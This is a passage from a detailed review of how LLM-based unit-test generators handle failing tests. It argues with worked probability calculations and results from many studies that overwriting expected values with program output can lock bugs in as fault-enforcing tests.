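| ChatUniTest | sends the error to the model | stops and does not count the test as generated |
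| MockMill | sends the error to the model | stops at the retry limit |
| GEM | asks the model up to three times | records the attempt as unsuccessful |
| TestGen-LLM | discards the test | no repair |
| Qodo Cover | discards the test and tells the model not to repeat it | no repair |
| Copilot's test command in 2024 | does not run the test | no repair |

This is a selection of well-documented tools, so the proportions in the table do not carry over to all test generators.

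### What the published count includes

Mughal and Bilal set out to classify studies by what a person could cite to defend an oracle's verdict. They searched three databases of published research on 31 May 2026 and found 2,245 distinct records. A language model screened the titles and abstracts and kept 178. Two reviewers checked these and a sample of 207 that the model had rejected. Mughal and Bilal included 54 studies after reading the full texts and found another 29 by following citations.

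They assigned each study a main source of authority and, where relevant, a supporting one, with a quotation to justify the choice. Two rounds of coding agreed on the main source in 40 of 48 studies from the database search and in 25 of the 29 found through citations. The final results were:

| Source of authority | Main source | Main or supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Specification or documentation | 35 | 42 |
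| Existing code or its tests | 17 | 31 |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 | 27 |
| Criteria supplied by a person | 7 | 25 |
| A separate implementation | 5 | 8 |
| An earlier version of the program | 2 | 7 |
| General signs of failure, such as crashes | 0 | 4 |

By this count, existing code or tests were the main authority in about a fifth of the studies and played some part in more than a third. Of the 17 studies in which they were the main authority, 16 dealt with general-purpose software, where unit-test generators are mostly used.

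These figures cover more than overwriting. The category includes oracles based on tests that developers had already written, since Mughal and Bilal treat such tests as a record of what the code does. It can also include expected values that a model infers by reading the code, without running anything. In 16 of the 83 studies, the model itself judges the program's behaviour rather than generating tests.

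The count is too narrow in other ways. Mughal and Bilal classified tools by the source a test's verdict relies on, not by what they do with failing tests. A tool that takes an expected value from documentation would fall in the largest category, even if it discards the test when the program's output differs. Running candidate assertions and removing those that fail is a common precaution in the studies they reviewed, although some use a program known to be correct.

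Their selection rules also exclude work that generates tests only to raise coverage, because it does not focus on the oracle. Such tools still need assertions that pass, and CoverUp and TestGen-LLM show how that requirement leads them to treat the program as right. The search terms leave a similar gap because they include "test oracle", "assertion generation" and "metamorphic testing", but not "unit test generation". The titles and abstracts of the papers on CoverUp, TestPilot, TestGen-LLM, ChatUniTest and MockMill contain none of the oracle and testing terms in the query. The search could easily have missed these papers, although the later citation search could have found some.

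Finally, Mughal and Bilal excluded preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. In *Large Language Models for Unit Testing*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) collected 105 papers on the subject up to March 2025 and found that around 40% had not been peer reviewed, even after screening for quality. Some will have appeared in journals or conference proceedings since, but a count limited to peer-reviewed work still leaves out a large part of a field in which most of the relevant tools are only a few years old.

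## When is the program's output more likely to be right than the test's?

A failing test means that either the expected value or the program is wrong, and most of these tools assume the expected value is wrong. Their developers have good reasons for this, but the reasons apply better to some code than to other code.

### The case for recording current behaviour

Language models are better at choosing an input than at working out the right output. *Nexus* (2025) examined the incorrect tests that GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, wrote from descriptions of programming tasks. On six of seven benchmarks, 80% to 91% of the errors were in the expected output and the rest were in the input. On the seventh, none were in the input. If the program is right, overwriting the expected output with the program's output corrects this kind of mistake, so YATE's developers, Konstantinou and colleagues, call a discarded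 test a "missed opportunity".

Code already in use is also mostly right, because people have had time to find and fix its faults. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, cite earlier research in which the vast majority of code changes caused no failures. They estimate from their own trials that a test generated to pass on one version of the code will fail on about 1% of later changes. A suite of tests that record the program's output therefore seldom interrupts anyone's work.

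Finally, a regression suite is meant to detect change. Fan, Gokkaya and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, use the term "Automated Regression Oracle" for an existing version of a program used as the standard for later ones. They recommend it for work that should leave behaviour unchanged, such as making code faster or reorganising it. For this purpose, a recorded value doesn't have to be correct. If the faulty `isLeapYear` returns `true` for 1900 and a programmer rewrites it only to make it faster, the new version should also return `true`. The model's original assertion, `assertFalse(isLeapYear(1900))`, couldn't detect a change in this behaviour because it was already failing. Fan and colleagues also warn that this method risks "baking in" incorrect behaviour.

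### Hardening and catching tests

In *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) draw on their work at Meta to distinguish hardening tests from catching tests. A hardening test passes on the current version and guards against faults in later ones, while a catching test fails on the current version and may therefore expose an existing fault.

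A hardening test is weak if it passes now and would correctly fail on at least one possible later version of the program. It is strong if passing now is also correct. A catching test is weak if it fails now, and strong if the program is also at fault.

Harman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a Python program in which each new product should start with an empty list of supplier locations. A test asserts `not locs`, which is true for an empty list but also for `None`, which means there is no list. If a bug sets the locations to `None`, the test passes when it should fail. The test can still catch a later version that starts with a filled list, so it is a weak hardening test but not a strong one. A better assertion checks that the list exists and is empty.

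Overwriting an assertion turns a catching test into a hardening test without establishing whether the test had caught a real fault. The model's assertion that 1900 is not a leap year was a strong catching test. After overwriting, the test can still detect a later version that crashes on 1900, but it will also fail on a version that adds the century rule. Harman and colleagues regard a test that misses a fault and then fails when someone fixes it as the most misleading of all. They call the habit of keeping only passing tests the "Regression Only Trap".

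They still support adding generated hardening tests to a project if an engineer first confirms that each test is right to pass. They expect this check to take seconds and to remove three of the five categories of misleading test they identify. That may be optimistic, since recorded assertions did not help people find more faults in the experiments by Fraser and colleagues. Once the assertion has been overwritten, the engineer also sees only `assertTrue(isLeapYear(1900))`, not the assertion it replaced. Showing both versions, as ReAssert did, would at least reveal that the model first wrote a different assertion. The risk is greater without any review. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) simulated developers who accept every generated test, and found more tests that enforced a planted fault than tests that revealed it.

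### When overwriting raises accuracy

A short calculation shows when overwriting makes expected values more accurate. Let *c* be the chance that the program returns the right value for a test's input, and *a* the chance that the model's expected value is right. Assume for now that the two are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the other.

Overwriting replaces every expected value with the program's output. It therefore raises accuracy only if the share of outputs that are right, *c*, is greater than the share of original expected values that are right, *a*.

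The same two numbers predict what a failing test means. A test fails in three situations:

- The program is right and the expected value is wrong, with probability *c*(1 − *a*). This is a false failure.
- The program is wrong and the expected value is right, with probability (1 − *c*)*a*. This is a real detection.
- Both are wrong and the values differ, with probability (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *m*). Here *m* is the chance that two wrong values coincide, in which case the test passes.

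Among failing tests, the program is therefore right in this share of cases:

```
c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a + (1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − m)]
```

Suppose that the model is right 70% of the time and that two wrong values never coincide, so *a* = 0.7 and *m* = 0. The table compares a reliable program with an unreliable one:

| Out of 100 tests | *c* = 0.95 | *c* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail | 33.5 | 58 |
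| Program right, expected value wrong | 28.5 (85% of failures) | 18 (31%) |
| Program wrong, expected value right | 3.5 (10%) | 28 (48%) |
| Both wrong | 1.5 (4%) | 12 (21%) |

With the reliable program, overwriting corrects 28.5 expected values and makes 3.5 correct ones wrong, so accuracy rises from 70% to 95%. With the unreliable program, it corrects 18 and makes 28 wrong, so accuracy falls to 60%. Almost half of the failures in the second case had correctly detected a bug, and overwriting removes all of them.

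Discarding the failing tests leaves only correct ones when *m* = 0, because a test can then pass only if the program and the expected value are both right. That leaves 66.5 tests for the reliable program and 42 for the unreliable one. Overwriting the failing tests instead of discarding them adds 28.5 correct tests and 5 incorrect ones for the reliable program, which a team might accept for the sake of coverage. For the unreliable program, it adds 18 correct tests and 40 incorrect ones.

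Better models weaken the argument for overwriting even if the program stays the same. If *c* is 0.95 and *a* rises from 0.7 to 0.95, false failures and real detections each make up 49% of failures. If *a* rises further, real detections become more common than false failures. A repair rule that helped with GPT-3.5 could therefore do harm with a stronger model.

*m* depends on the type of output. A function that returns true or false has only one possible wrong answer for each input, so *m* is 1: whenever the program and the test are both wrong, they agree and the test passes. The program is then right in 89% of failures at *c* = 0.95 and in 39% at *c* = 0.6. The condition for overwriting to help stays the same because it does not depend on *m*.

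### How often is the model's expected value right?

If a program is correct, the share of tests that pass gives a rough estimate of *a*. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2026) reports pass rates for the same six Java projects as the YATE study. It reruns four test generators, including CoverUp, with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, and compares them with a plain prompt followed by up to five rounds of error messages. The generators' extra steps no longer gave them an advantage. With GPT-4o-mini, the plain prompt covered 50% of the lines when it was used to write tests for one method at a time, while the four generators covered 24% to 42%.

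Even so, averaged over the three models, only about 56% of the plain tests passed when a model wrote tests for a whole class, and 59% when it worked on one method at a time. Some of the others did not compile. Among the whole-class tests that compiled, the pass rate reached 85% for Llama 3.3, well above GPT-4o-mini's 57% in the YATE comparison.

These shares are only a loose guide to *a*. A test with three assertions passes only if all three hold, so the accuracy of a single expected value is probably higher. Konstantinou and colleagues also traced some failures to badly configured mocks. But the models may have changed some expected values to match the program in response to the rounds of error messages, which would raise the pass rate.

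The experiment by Li and colleagues avoids some of these problems, because GPT-5-mini wrote only one missing assertion per test and got no feedback. Of the tests that compiled and did not crash, 78% passed. That suggests *a* is slightly under 0.8 for established Java code, although some of the passing assertions may have checked very little.

Accuracy can be much lower when the answer requires a difficult calculation. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, gave two small models the statements of programming-contest problems and asked for inputs with expected outputs. They scored the models only on inputs for which several programs accepted by the contest sites all gave the same output. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B matched that output 28% of the time on one set of problems and 44% on another. Qwen3.5-9B, with its reasoning mode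 off, reached 50% and 59%. Larger models that reason before answering would probably do better.

A model can also derive an expected value by tracing the code. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), the best model setting predicted a program's final output correctly for 93% of shorter inputs and 77% of longer ones. These figures measure accuracy about what the program does, which is not the same as *a*. If a model made a slip while tracing the code, overwriting the value loses no information about the intended behaviour, because the value held none. The defence of overwriting is strongest here, and it suits tools such as TestART that remove the comments first. But a pipeline usually has no record of whether the model traced the code or relied on a rule it knew.

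Many generated tests fail for reasons unrelated to the expected value. In *XREPOTEST*, Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to write tests for functions in real Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby projects. Tests by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 passed 6% to 27% of the time, depending on the language. Le Quang and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to calls to functions that do not exist. Replacing an expected value cannot fix such a test, and recording the exception could make it worse. In Ruby, for example, a call to a missing method usually raises an exception only when the test runs, so a rule like YATE's would produce a test that passes because the method is missing.

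Generated tests seem to be improving. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) reports critical flaws in 10.3% of 233 sampled tests that Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models wrote for the Quay project, but in only 3.7% of 214 tests by later models. The comparison doesn't give a value for *a*, because it covers one project and counts weak assertions and poor setup as well as wrong expectations. If *a* is rising too, programs must be increasingly reliable for overwriting to help.

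### How often is the program right?

For mature code, a *c* of 0.95 or more is a plausible assumption, though not a measured value. *c* depends heavily on the tests' inputs. The faulty `isLeapYear` gives the wrong answer for only three years in every 400, so it is right more than 99% of the time on randomly chosen years. But a good tester would choose the years deliberately, perhaps 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000. The function is wrong about 1900, so *c* for these tests is 0.75. A model that applies the leap-year rules correctly would get all four right, and overwriting its expected values with the program's output would reduce their accuracy from 100% to 75%.

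Testers look for boundary cases because programmers often get them wrong, so a program is likely to be less reliable on its tests than in everyday use. Recent changes to an old program also deserve less trust than the code around them. Becker and colleagues used catching tests on recent changes at Meta and reported 41 suspected faults to engineers, who confirmed 8 of them.

For freshly generated code, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DuET*, provide estimates of both *a* and *c* on the same inputs. They used 76 test-output problems from early 2024. Each model either predicted the output directly from the problem description or wrote a program, which a computer then ran. In both cases, Han and colleagues combined several attempts by majority vote:

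| Model | Direct prediction right (*a*) | Generated program's output right (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.4% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.5% | 71.5% |
| Mistral Large | 59.2% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 46.3% |

Replacing each model's predictions with the outputs of its programs would have raised accuracy by only two percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo and lowered it by 3.5 for Mistral Large. The smallest model would have gained the most, because its direct predictions were poor. With so few problems, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but no model's programs came close to the reliability that people assume for mature code.

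Han and colleagues also looked separately at problems where GPT-4 Turbo's generated code failed on at least one test input. On these problems, running the code gave the right output only 39.4% of the time. These problems were probably harder, so direct prediction may have been less accurate too. Still, evidence of a fault in a program makes its other outputs less trustworthy.

All four models are old, and current ones write correct programs more often. A *c* of 0.6 would be too pessimistic for simple tasks today, but it remains realistic for tasks near the limit of what a model can do. Reinforcement learning depends on such tasks, because a model learns little from a problem it always solves.

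### When one model writes both the program and the test

The calculation assumed that errors in the program and the test are independent. This is doubtful if the same model writes both. A model that leaves the century rule out of `isLeapYear` may make the same mistake in the test. The program then returns `true` for 1900, and the test passes because it expects `true`.

Suppose that *c* is 0.6 and that the expected value is right 90% of the time when the program is right, but only 40% of the time when the program is wrong, so *a* is still 0.7. Suppose also that when both are wrong, their values match half the time. Out of 100 tests, 34 now fail, compared with 58 before. The expected value is right in 16 of them, the program is right in 6, and both are wrong in the other 12. Another 12 tests pass even though both values are wrong.

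Overwriting still reduces accuracy from 70% to 60%, since the comparison between *a* and *c* doesn't require independence. But even before any repair, the tests now detect the program's mistake in 16 cases instead of 28. Changing the repair rule wouldn't fix the 12 wrong tests that pass, because they never reach the repair step.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much a model's own faulty code affects the tests it writes. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write programs for three sets of Python tasks and kept only programs that gave wrong outputs, leaving out the most obvious faults. Each model then wrote tests either in the same conversation, after the faulty program, or in a new conversation with only the task description. The pipeline repaired compile errors but did not change the assertions,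 so overwriting could not have affected the results.

The tests that models wrote after seeing the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 18 for GPT-4.1-mini. Asking a model to reason step by step or check its tests afterwards did not remove the disadvantage of seeing the code.

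The code alone seems to be enough to cause much of this. When the models saw the description and the faulty program in a new conversation, they detected 13 percentage points fewer faults on average than with the description alone, and just 2 points more than with the program alone. The tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently, yet they detected more faults, which suggests that their expected values were better.

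Even the 25% may understate what independent tests could achieve. A new conversation hides the faulty program, but the same model may misread the task description in the same way again.

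## What do the generated tests do when the program is faulty?

Researchers answer this question by running each generated test on two versions of a program, one with a known fault and one without it. There are four possible outcomes. The leap-year function, whose faulty version lacks the century rule, can produce all of them:

| Assertion | Faulty function | Corrected function | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
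| `assertFalse(isLeapYear(1900))` | fails | passes | fault-revealing |
| `assertTrue(isLeapYear(1900))` | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |
| `assertTrue(isLeapYear(2024))` | passes | passes | cannot tell the versions apart |
| `assertTrue(isLeapYear(2023))` | fails | fails | wrong about both versions |

A fault-revealing test exposes the bug, while a fault-enforcing test passes when the bug is present and fails once someone fixes it. The assertion about 2024 is correct but unrelated to the fault, and the assertion about 2023 is wrong for both the faulty and the fixed program.

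When the program is faulty, a pipeline that keeps only passing tests cannot keep one that reveals the fault. Each test it keeps either enforces the fault, and so fails on the corrected program, or passes on both the faulty and corrected versions. The proportion of each depends on the program, the model and how the pipeline handles failures.

### Faulty student programs

Mathews and Nagappan ran three tools on 287 faulty Python programs that students in an introductory course had written for four assignments. Each program passed at least one of the course's tests and failed at least one other. A reference solution to the same assignment served as the corrected version. CoverUp and CoverAgent, the tool now called Qodo Cover, used GPT-4o and kept only passing tests, while Copilot's test command did not run its tests. Mathews and Nagappan also recorded what CoverUp and CoverAgent threw away:

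| Result of the generated tests | Copilot | CoverAgent | CoverUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail on the student's program, pass on the reference | 194 | 470 (rejected) | 400 (rejected) |
| Pass on the student's program, fail on the reference | 12 | 171 | 62 |
| Pass on both | 15 | 116 | 29 |
| Fail on both | 66 | 1,296 (rejected) | 235 (rejected) |

CoverAgent finished with a test suite for all 287 programs, and 171 of these suites (60%) were fault-enforcing. CoverUp finished with suites for 91 programs because its repairs failed for the other 196. Of those 91 suites, 62 (68%) were fault-enforcing. Both tools made several attempts at each program. CoverAgent rejected 470 attempts that would have exposed a bug, and CoverUp rejected 400.

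The percentages describe whole suites, and a suite fails if any of its tests fails. A suite of ten tests with one fault-enforcing test therefore counts as fault-enforcing, so the share of individual tests that enforced a bug was probably much lower. This way of counting also favors Copilot. If one of its suites contained both a fault-revealing and a fault-enforcing test, the suite failed on both versions and was counted among the 66. The real gap between Copilot and the other two tools is probably smaller than the table suggests.

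These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from a 2024 model, older versions of the tools and very short programs. But fault-revealing tests would be rejected with any model, because of the rule that every test must pass.

Mathews and Nagappan also tried CoverUp and CoverAgent on a few known bugs in larger projects. For more than three years, SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, listed the Morse code for the digit 1 as four dashes, without the dot that should come first. Both tools, when run on the faulty program, discarded the tests that encoded a 1. The remaining tests did not enforce the bug, but none checked the one digit that was wrong.

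### Copying a fault without any repair

A model can also write a fault-enforcing test on its first attempt. Mathews and Nagappan gave Copilot a function called `find_sum` that mistakenly returned `a + b + 1`. Copilot wrote tests that expected the sum of 1 and 2 to be 4 and the sum of 0 and 0 to be 1. It did not run the tests, so it could not have taken these values from a failure message. It must have worked them out from the code, despite the function's name.

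Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often this happens with real bugs. They used Defects4J, a collection of bugs from open-source Java projects that includes the developers' fix for each one, and selected 318 methods affected by 233 bugs. They showed each model either the buggy or the fixed method and asked for tests, which they then ran on both versions. They tested 11 models, two of them both with and without reasoning. The averages were:

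| Method shown to the model | Tests written | Fault-enforcing | Fault-revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy | 3,541 | 138 (3.8%) | 104 (3.0%) |
| Fixed | 3,579 | 16 (0.5%) | 304 (8.5%) |

No pipeline repaired or filtered these tests. With the buggy method in the prompt, the models wrote about eight times as many fault-enforcing tests and a third as many fault-revealing ones as they did with the fixed method. A developer looking for an unknown bug doesn't have the fixed method, so the second row is not a practical alternative, but it shows how much of the problem came from the code in the prompt.

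One bug was in a method that compares two pieces of text. The method should treat the text "abc" as equal to a `StringBuilder` (another Java object for holding text) that contains "abc". The buggy version returned `false`, and a model given that version wrote a test requiring `false`.

Zhao and colleagues found that about 94% of the tests that passed on a buggy program also passed on the fixed version, usually because their inputs didn't trigger the bug. They therefore criticise an earlier study, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), for counting every test that passed on buggy code as a sign that the code had misled the model. The earlier study's bug-detection figures don't depend on that measure. In three sets of programming exercises, tests detected an average of 47.4% of the bugs when the models had seen correct code and 38.1% when they had seen incorrect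 code.

More capable models may copy faults more often, because a model that is good at working out what code does will also describe a bug accurately. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 4.6% of the tests from reasoning models were fault-enforcing when the prompt contained buggy code, compared with 2.9% for the other models. The models that wrote the most fault-revealing tests from fixed code also tended to write the most fault-enforcing tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90. This is partly because some models write more tests, but the correlation was still 0.72 when Zhao and colleagues compared percentages.

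### Actual or expected behaviour?

Models can also fail to recognise a correct assertion when the code contradicts it. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) showed four models assertions with code from 24 Java projects and asked whether each assertion was correct. The code was either the original or a version with a planted fault. An assertion that matched the intended behaviour was correct in both cases, so a model that judged by that behaviour should have accepted it equally often with either version.

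All four models accepted correct assertions less often when the code was faulty. With the whole class and its documentation in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of them when the code was correct and 47% when it was faulty. For DeepSeek V3, the share fell from 55% to 39%. GPT-3.5 and Codestral dropped by 7 and 9 percentage points. The models therefore relied partly on the code, even when documentation was available. But three of the four judged assertions poorly even when the code was correct, rejecting at least 40% of the correct ones.

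Names gave the models some information about what a program should do. In a second experiment, Konstantinou and colleagues replaced the names of developers' tests and variables with labels such as `test0` and `var1`. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1%. This matters for pipelines that combine a model with an older generator such as EvoSuite, whose tests have similarly uninformative names.

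Konstantinou and colleagues also had the models write assertions, but only for correct code, so that part of the study measured how often the models described a working program correctly. It didn't test whether they would have copied a fault.

The 2026 follow-up, *On the risk of coding before testing*, did have models write tests for faulty code. As described earlier, fault detection fell from 25% for tests written from the task description alone to about 14% for tests written after the faulty program. This drop occurred without any assertion repair. Both percentages apply to faults that are hard to find. For each task, Konstantinou and colleagues chose the faulty program that failed the fewest existing tests and left out any program that failed more than half.

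They looked for other explanations of the drop and found none that fitted. The two groups of tests ran about the same share of the code, usually more than 95%. Writing more tests did not help. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the description alone. When it saw the faulty code and then checked its own tests with a series of questions, it wrote 7,789, but its fault detection was 7.6 percentage points lower.

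Across the five models, fault detection was 15.5 points lower when the model summarised the faulty code before writing tests than when it was given the task description alone. This is a bad sign for tools such as MUTGEN that give the model a summary in place of the original comments, because a summary of faulty code can describe the fault as intended behaviour.

Konstantinou and colleagues found that, on one set of short Python exercises, models that saw only an altered task description detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than models that saw the original description together with the faulty program. The altered descriptions came from earlier work by Akli and colleagues and were deliberately vague or incomplete, or had different syntax and formatting.

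### When the model remembers the right program

Models don't always write tests that match what the given code does. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) made small changes to short public programs in Java and Python, such as ending a loop one step early or swapping a plus for a minus. They then gave each altered program to one of eight models in a new session and asked for tests that would pass and cover as much of the code as possible.

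One of the original programs read a list of words and counted the different ones. The altered version ignored the last word. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different words and an expected count of 10, although the program it was given returned 9.

The models wrote 119,163 tests for programs whose behaviour had changed, and 23,977 of these failed. Of the failing tests, 23,737 passed on the original program and ran the altered part of the code. Haroon and colleagues consider this a weakness, because they treat the altered program as the new requirement and the prompt contained no other requirement. But if the alteration had been an accidental bug, these same tests would have revealed it, and they make up about 20% of all the tests, compared with 3% in the Defects4J experiment.

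The most likely reason for the difference is familiarity. The programs came from a widely used public dataset, so the models may have seen them in training, whereas a model has no such memory of a company's private code. Haroon and colleagues also kept only programs for which the model had already written a fully passing test suite. Memory can't fully explain the results, though, because the average pass rate also fell from 100% to 79% after edits that left the behaviour unchanged, such as adding an empty `else` block. Tests based on the original behaviour should still have passed on those programs.

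The other 95,186 tests passed on the altered programs. Haroon and colleagues do not report how many of them would have failed on the originals, so their results cannot show whether more tests revealed faults than enforced them. The results do show that a model sometimes writes the correct expected result even when the code returns a different one. A pipeline that overwrites failing assertions would have replaced the correct result in every such test.

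### Faults in pull requests

Charoosaei and colleagues carried out the largest study of fault-enforcing tests in realistic projects. They took 145 pull requests, which are sets of changes proposed by developers, from three large Python projects: SciPy, a library for scientific computing; Qiskit, IBM's software for quantum computing; and pandas, a library for data analysis. All of the changes had already become part of the projects, so the researchers treated the resulting code as correct.

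They made 60,780 faulty versions of this code, each with one small artificial change in or near the functions the pull request had modified. They then ran the project's own tests and discarded every fault those tests caught, assuming a developer would have noticed it. For each remaining fault, a model had up to eight attempts to write a test that passed on the correct code and failed on the faulty version. If it didn't succeed, they discarded the fault, since it might not have affected the program's behaviour.

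Next, Claude Haiku 4.5 played the part of a test generator. It saw the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it and the differences between the two, but never the correct version. It wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to revise it until it passed on the faulty code and covered those lines. An ordinary pipeline would have discarded a test that still failed after the last turn. Charoosaei and colleagues kept such tests if they covered the lines, so that they could count how many had found the fault:

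| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults with a generated test | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Pass on both versions | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fail on both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The percentages cover 16,416 faults, about 27% of those planted, that the project's own tests had missed but some other test could catch. They show how often the generated test would help to keep such a fault in place. They do not mean that 8% to 17% of all generated tests enforce bugs, because much of the code that people test has no bug in the relevant place.

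If a pipeline discarded the failing tests as usual, 21% of the remaining tests in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas would be fault-enforcing, and none would be fault-revealing.

The exact shares are uncertain because pull requests differ widely. For SciPy, the 95% confidence interval for the fault-enforcing share runs from 8% to 26%. Planted faults led to at least one fault-enforcing test in 92 of the 145 pull requests. In every project, however, fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by a factor of 3.5 to 6.5. Real bugs may be harder to reveal than these artificial faults. Charoosaei and colleagues note that many of the faults the tests revealed were obvious and unrealistic.

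In SciPy pull request 20284, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the code with its default settings raised an error. The generated test required this error, so it passed on the faulty code and would fail after a fix. A reviewer might well have asked why the default settings should produce an error, but the test results would not have prompted the question.

Depending on the project, 37% to 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an exception, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing tests. Rules that turn an unexpected exception into an expected one, like those in TestART and YATE, could add more fault-enforcing tests of this type. But exceptions don't account for the whole imbalance. When Charoosaei and colleagues left out every test that expected an exception, there were still 2.6 to 4.3 times as many fault-enforcing tests as fault-revealing ones.

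Charoosaei and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the fault-enforcing tests. The model may mistake the faulty behaviour for the intended behaviour when it first writes the test, or it may start with a correct expected value and change it because the pipeline requires a passing test. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two, and they leave that to future work.

### What happens when someone fixes the bug

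A fault-enforcing test causes no visible trouble until someone fixes the fault, and that person usually had nothing to do with the test. Suppose a user complains that a calendar shows 29 February 1900. A developer adds the century rule to `isLeapYear`, and `assertTrue(isLeapYear(1900))` fails. The developer now has to find out whether the change broke something or the test was already wrong.

With leap years, this takes a moment. With a company's discount rule, the developer may have to check the history of both the program and the test and ask colleagues what the rule was meant to be. A cautious developer might even undo the fix. The study by Charoosaei and colleagues was a simulation without human participants, so it didn't measure how long developers spend on such a failure or how often they make the wrong choice.

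A tool that repairs existing tests after a change, such as ReAssert or TestUpdater, could fix the problem by replacing `true` with `false`, but someone would first have to confirm that the developer's change was right.

To see how long fault-enforcing tests last, Charoosaei and colleagues carried 2,480 of them, together with their faults, through up to 49 later pull requests. At the end, 83% to 91% were still fault-enforcing. In nearly all the other cases, developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault, so the researchers could no longer plant it. This durability is expected, because a test normally keeps passing until the behaviour it checks changes, and nobody in the simulation was trying to correct the tests. The period was also fairly short, with a median of four to nine months depending on the project.

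In SciPy, one of the developers' own tests later failed on the planted fault in 36% of cases. The project would then have had two contradictory tests, one failing because of the bug and the other due to fail once someone fixed it. In Qiskit and pandas, a developer's test failed in only 6% and 8% of cases. For most of the faults in those projects, the generated test was the only one that checked the affected behaviour, and it asserted the wrong result.

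Charoosaei and colleagues also simulated projects that accept one faulty pull request after another. They started with one fault and its fault-enforcing test, then added another such pair at later pull requests where one was available. By the end, the simulated SciPy histories contained 13.2 faults on average, and generated tests still enforced 12.1 of them. The averages were 9.4 out of 10.5 for Qiskit and 8.7 out of 10.5 for pandas. The faults hardly ever interfered with each other. In 44,974 test runs, other faults made a fault-enforcing test fail only 55 times.

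The projects' own tests caught at least 14% to 30% of the accumulated faults. The true share could be as high as 34% to 57%, because some tests failed only when all the faults were present, and the researchers couldn't tell which fault caused the failure. They describe the simulation as a deliberately adverse stress test. It added a fault at about every second pull request, a rate that only a very careless real project would match. The simulation does suggest that these tests don't cancel each other out as they build up.

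### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tests the same pipeline on faulty programs with and without overwriting expected values, and such a comparison seems to be missing from the published research. CoverAgent discards failing tests, while CoverUp asks a model to revise them, as did Charoosaei and colleagues. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, points out that a pipeline can use the result of a test run to repair a test, reject it, request another or redirect the search, and that calling all of these "execution-guided" hides the difference.

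Researchers have compared repair methods on code they assumed to be correct. YATE's ablation study compared its rules with plain feedback to the model, and Li and colleagues compared ChatAssert's repeated repairs with a single prompt. Neither experiment could produce a fault-enforcing test as defined here, because such a test must fail on a corrected version of the program, and neither experiment had one.

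*RESTestBench* (Kogler, Dornauer and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison on faulty programs. It covers three web services, which other programs use by sending requests over a network. The researchers wrote 106 requirements, each in a precise and a vague form, and created 228 faults by hand, each of which broke a particular requirement. Ten models wrote a test from each requirement, either in a single step or with up to three rounds of refinement. In each round, the test ran against the service, and the model saw the results and decided whether to revise the test. The service was correct in one condition and faulty in the other.

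Every model's tests caught fewer faults after refinement against a faulty service than after refinement against a correct one. With precise requirements, four of the ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, did worse after refinement against a faulty service than with no refinement. Kogler and colleagues suggest that the models adapted their assertions to the faulty behaviour.

With vague requirements, refinement could help even when the service was faulty. GPT-5 Nano's tests caught about 51% of the faults without refinement and 80% after refinement against the correct service. The average after refinement against correct and faulty services was 70%, which implies about 60% for the faulty ones. GPT-5 Mini's results follow almost the same pattern. Running a test against a service also reveals ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong address or a missing field, and correcting these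 probably improved the tests more than adapting to the fault weakened them.

This was not overwriting, however, because the model could leave a failing test alone. It was given the requirement and asked whether a failure came from a mistake in the test or a fault in the service. Kogler and colleagues expect a tool that always treats the program as right to score zero against faulty services, but they did not test one.

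Zhao and colleagues also measured the effect of repeated feedback. After three rounds in which the models saw the buggy method and the error messages, the average number of fault-enforcing tests had risen by 32 and the number of fault-revealing tests by 18. The first drafts had contained 138 and 104, so the ratio of enforcing to revealing tests was higher among the additions. But the feedback went to tests that failed to execute, and the procedure followed ChatTester, which repairs compile errors. Many of the added tests may have been ones that did not compile before, so the result provides little evidence about changes to expected values.

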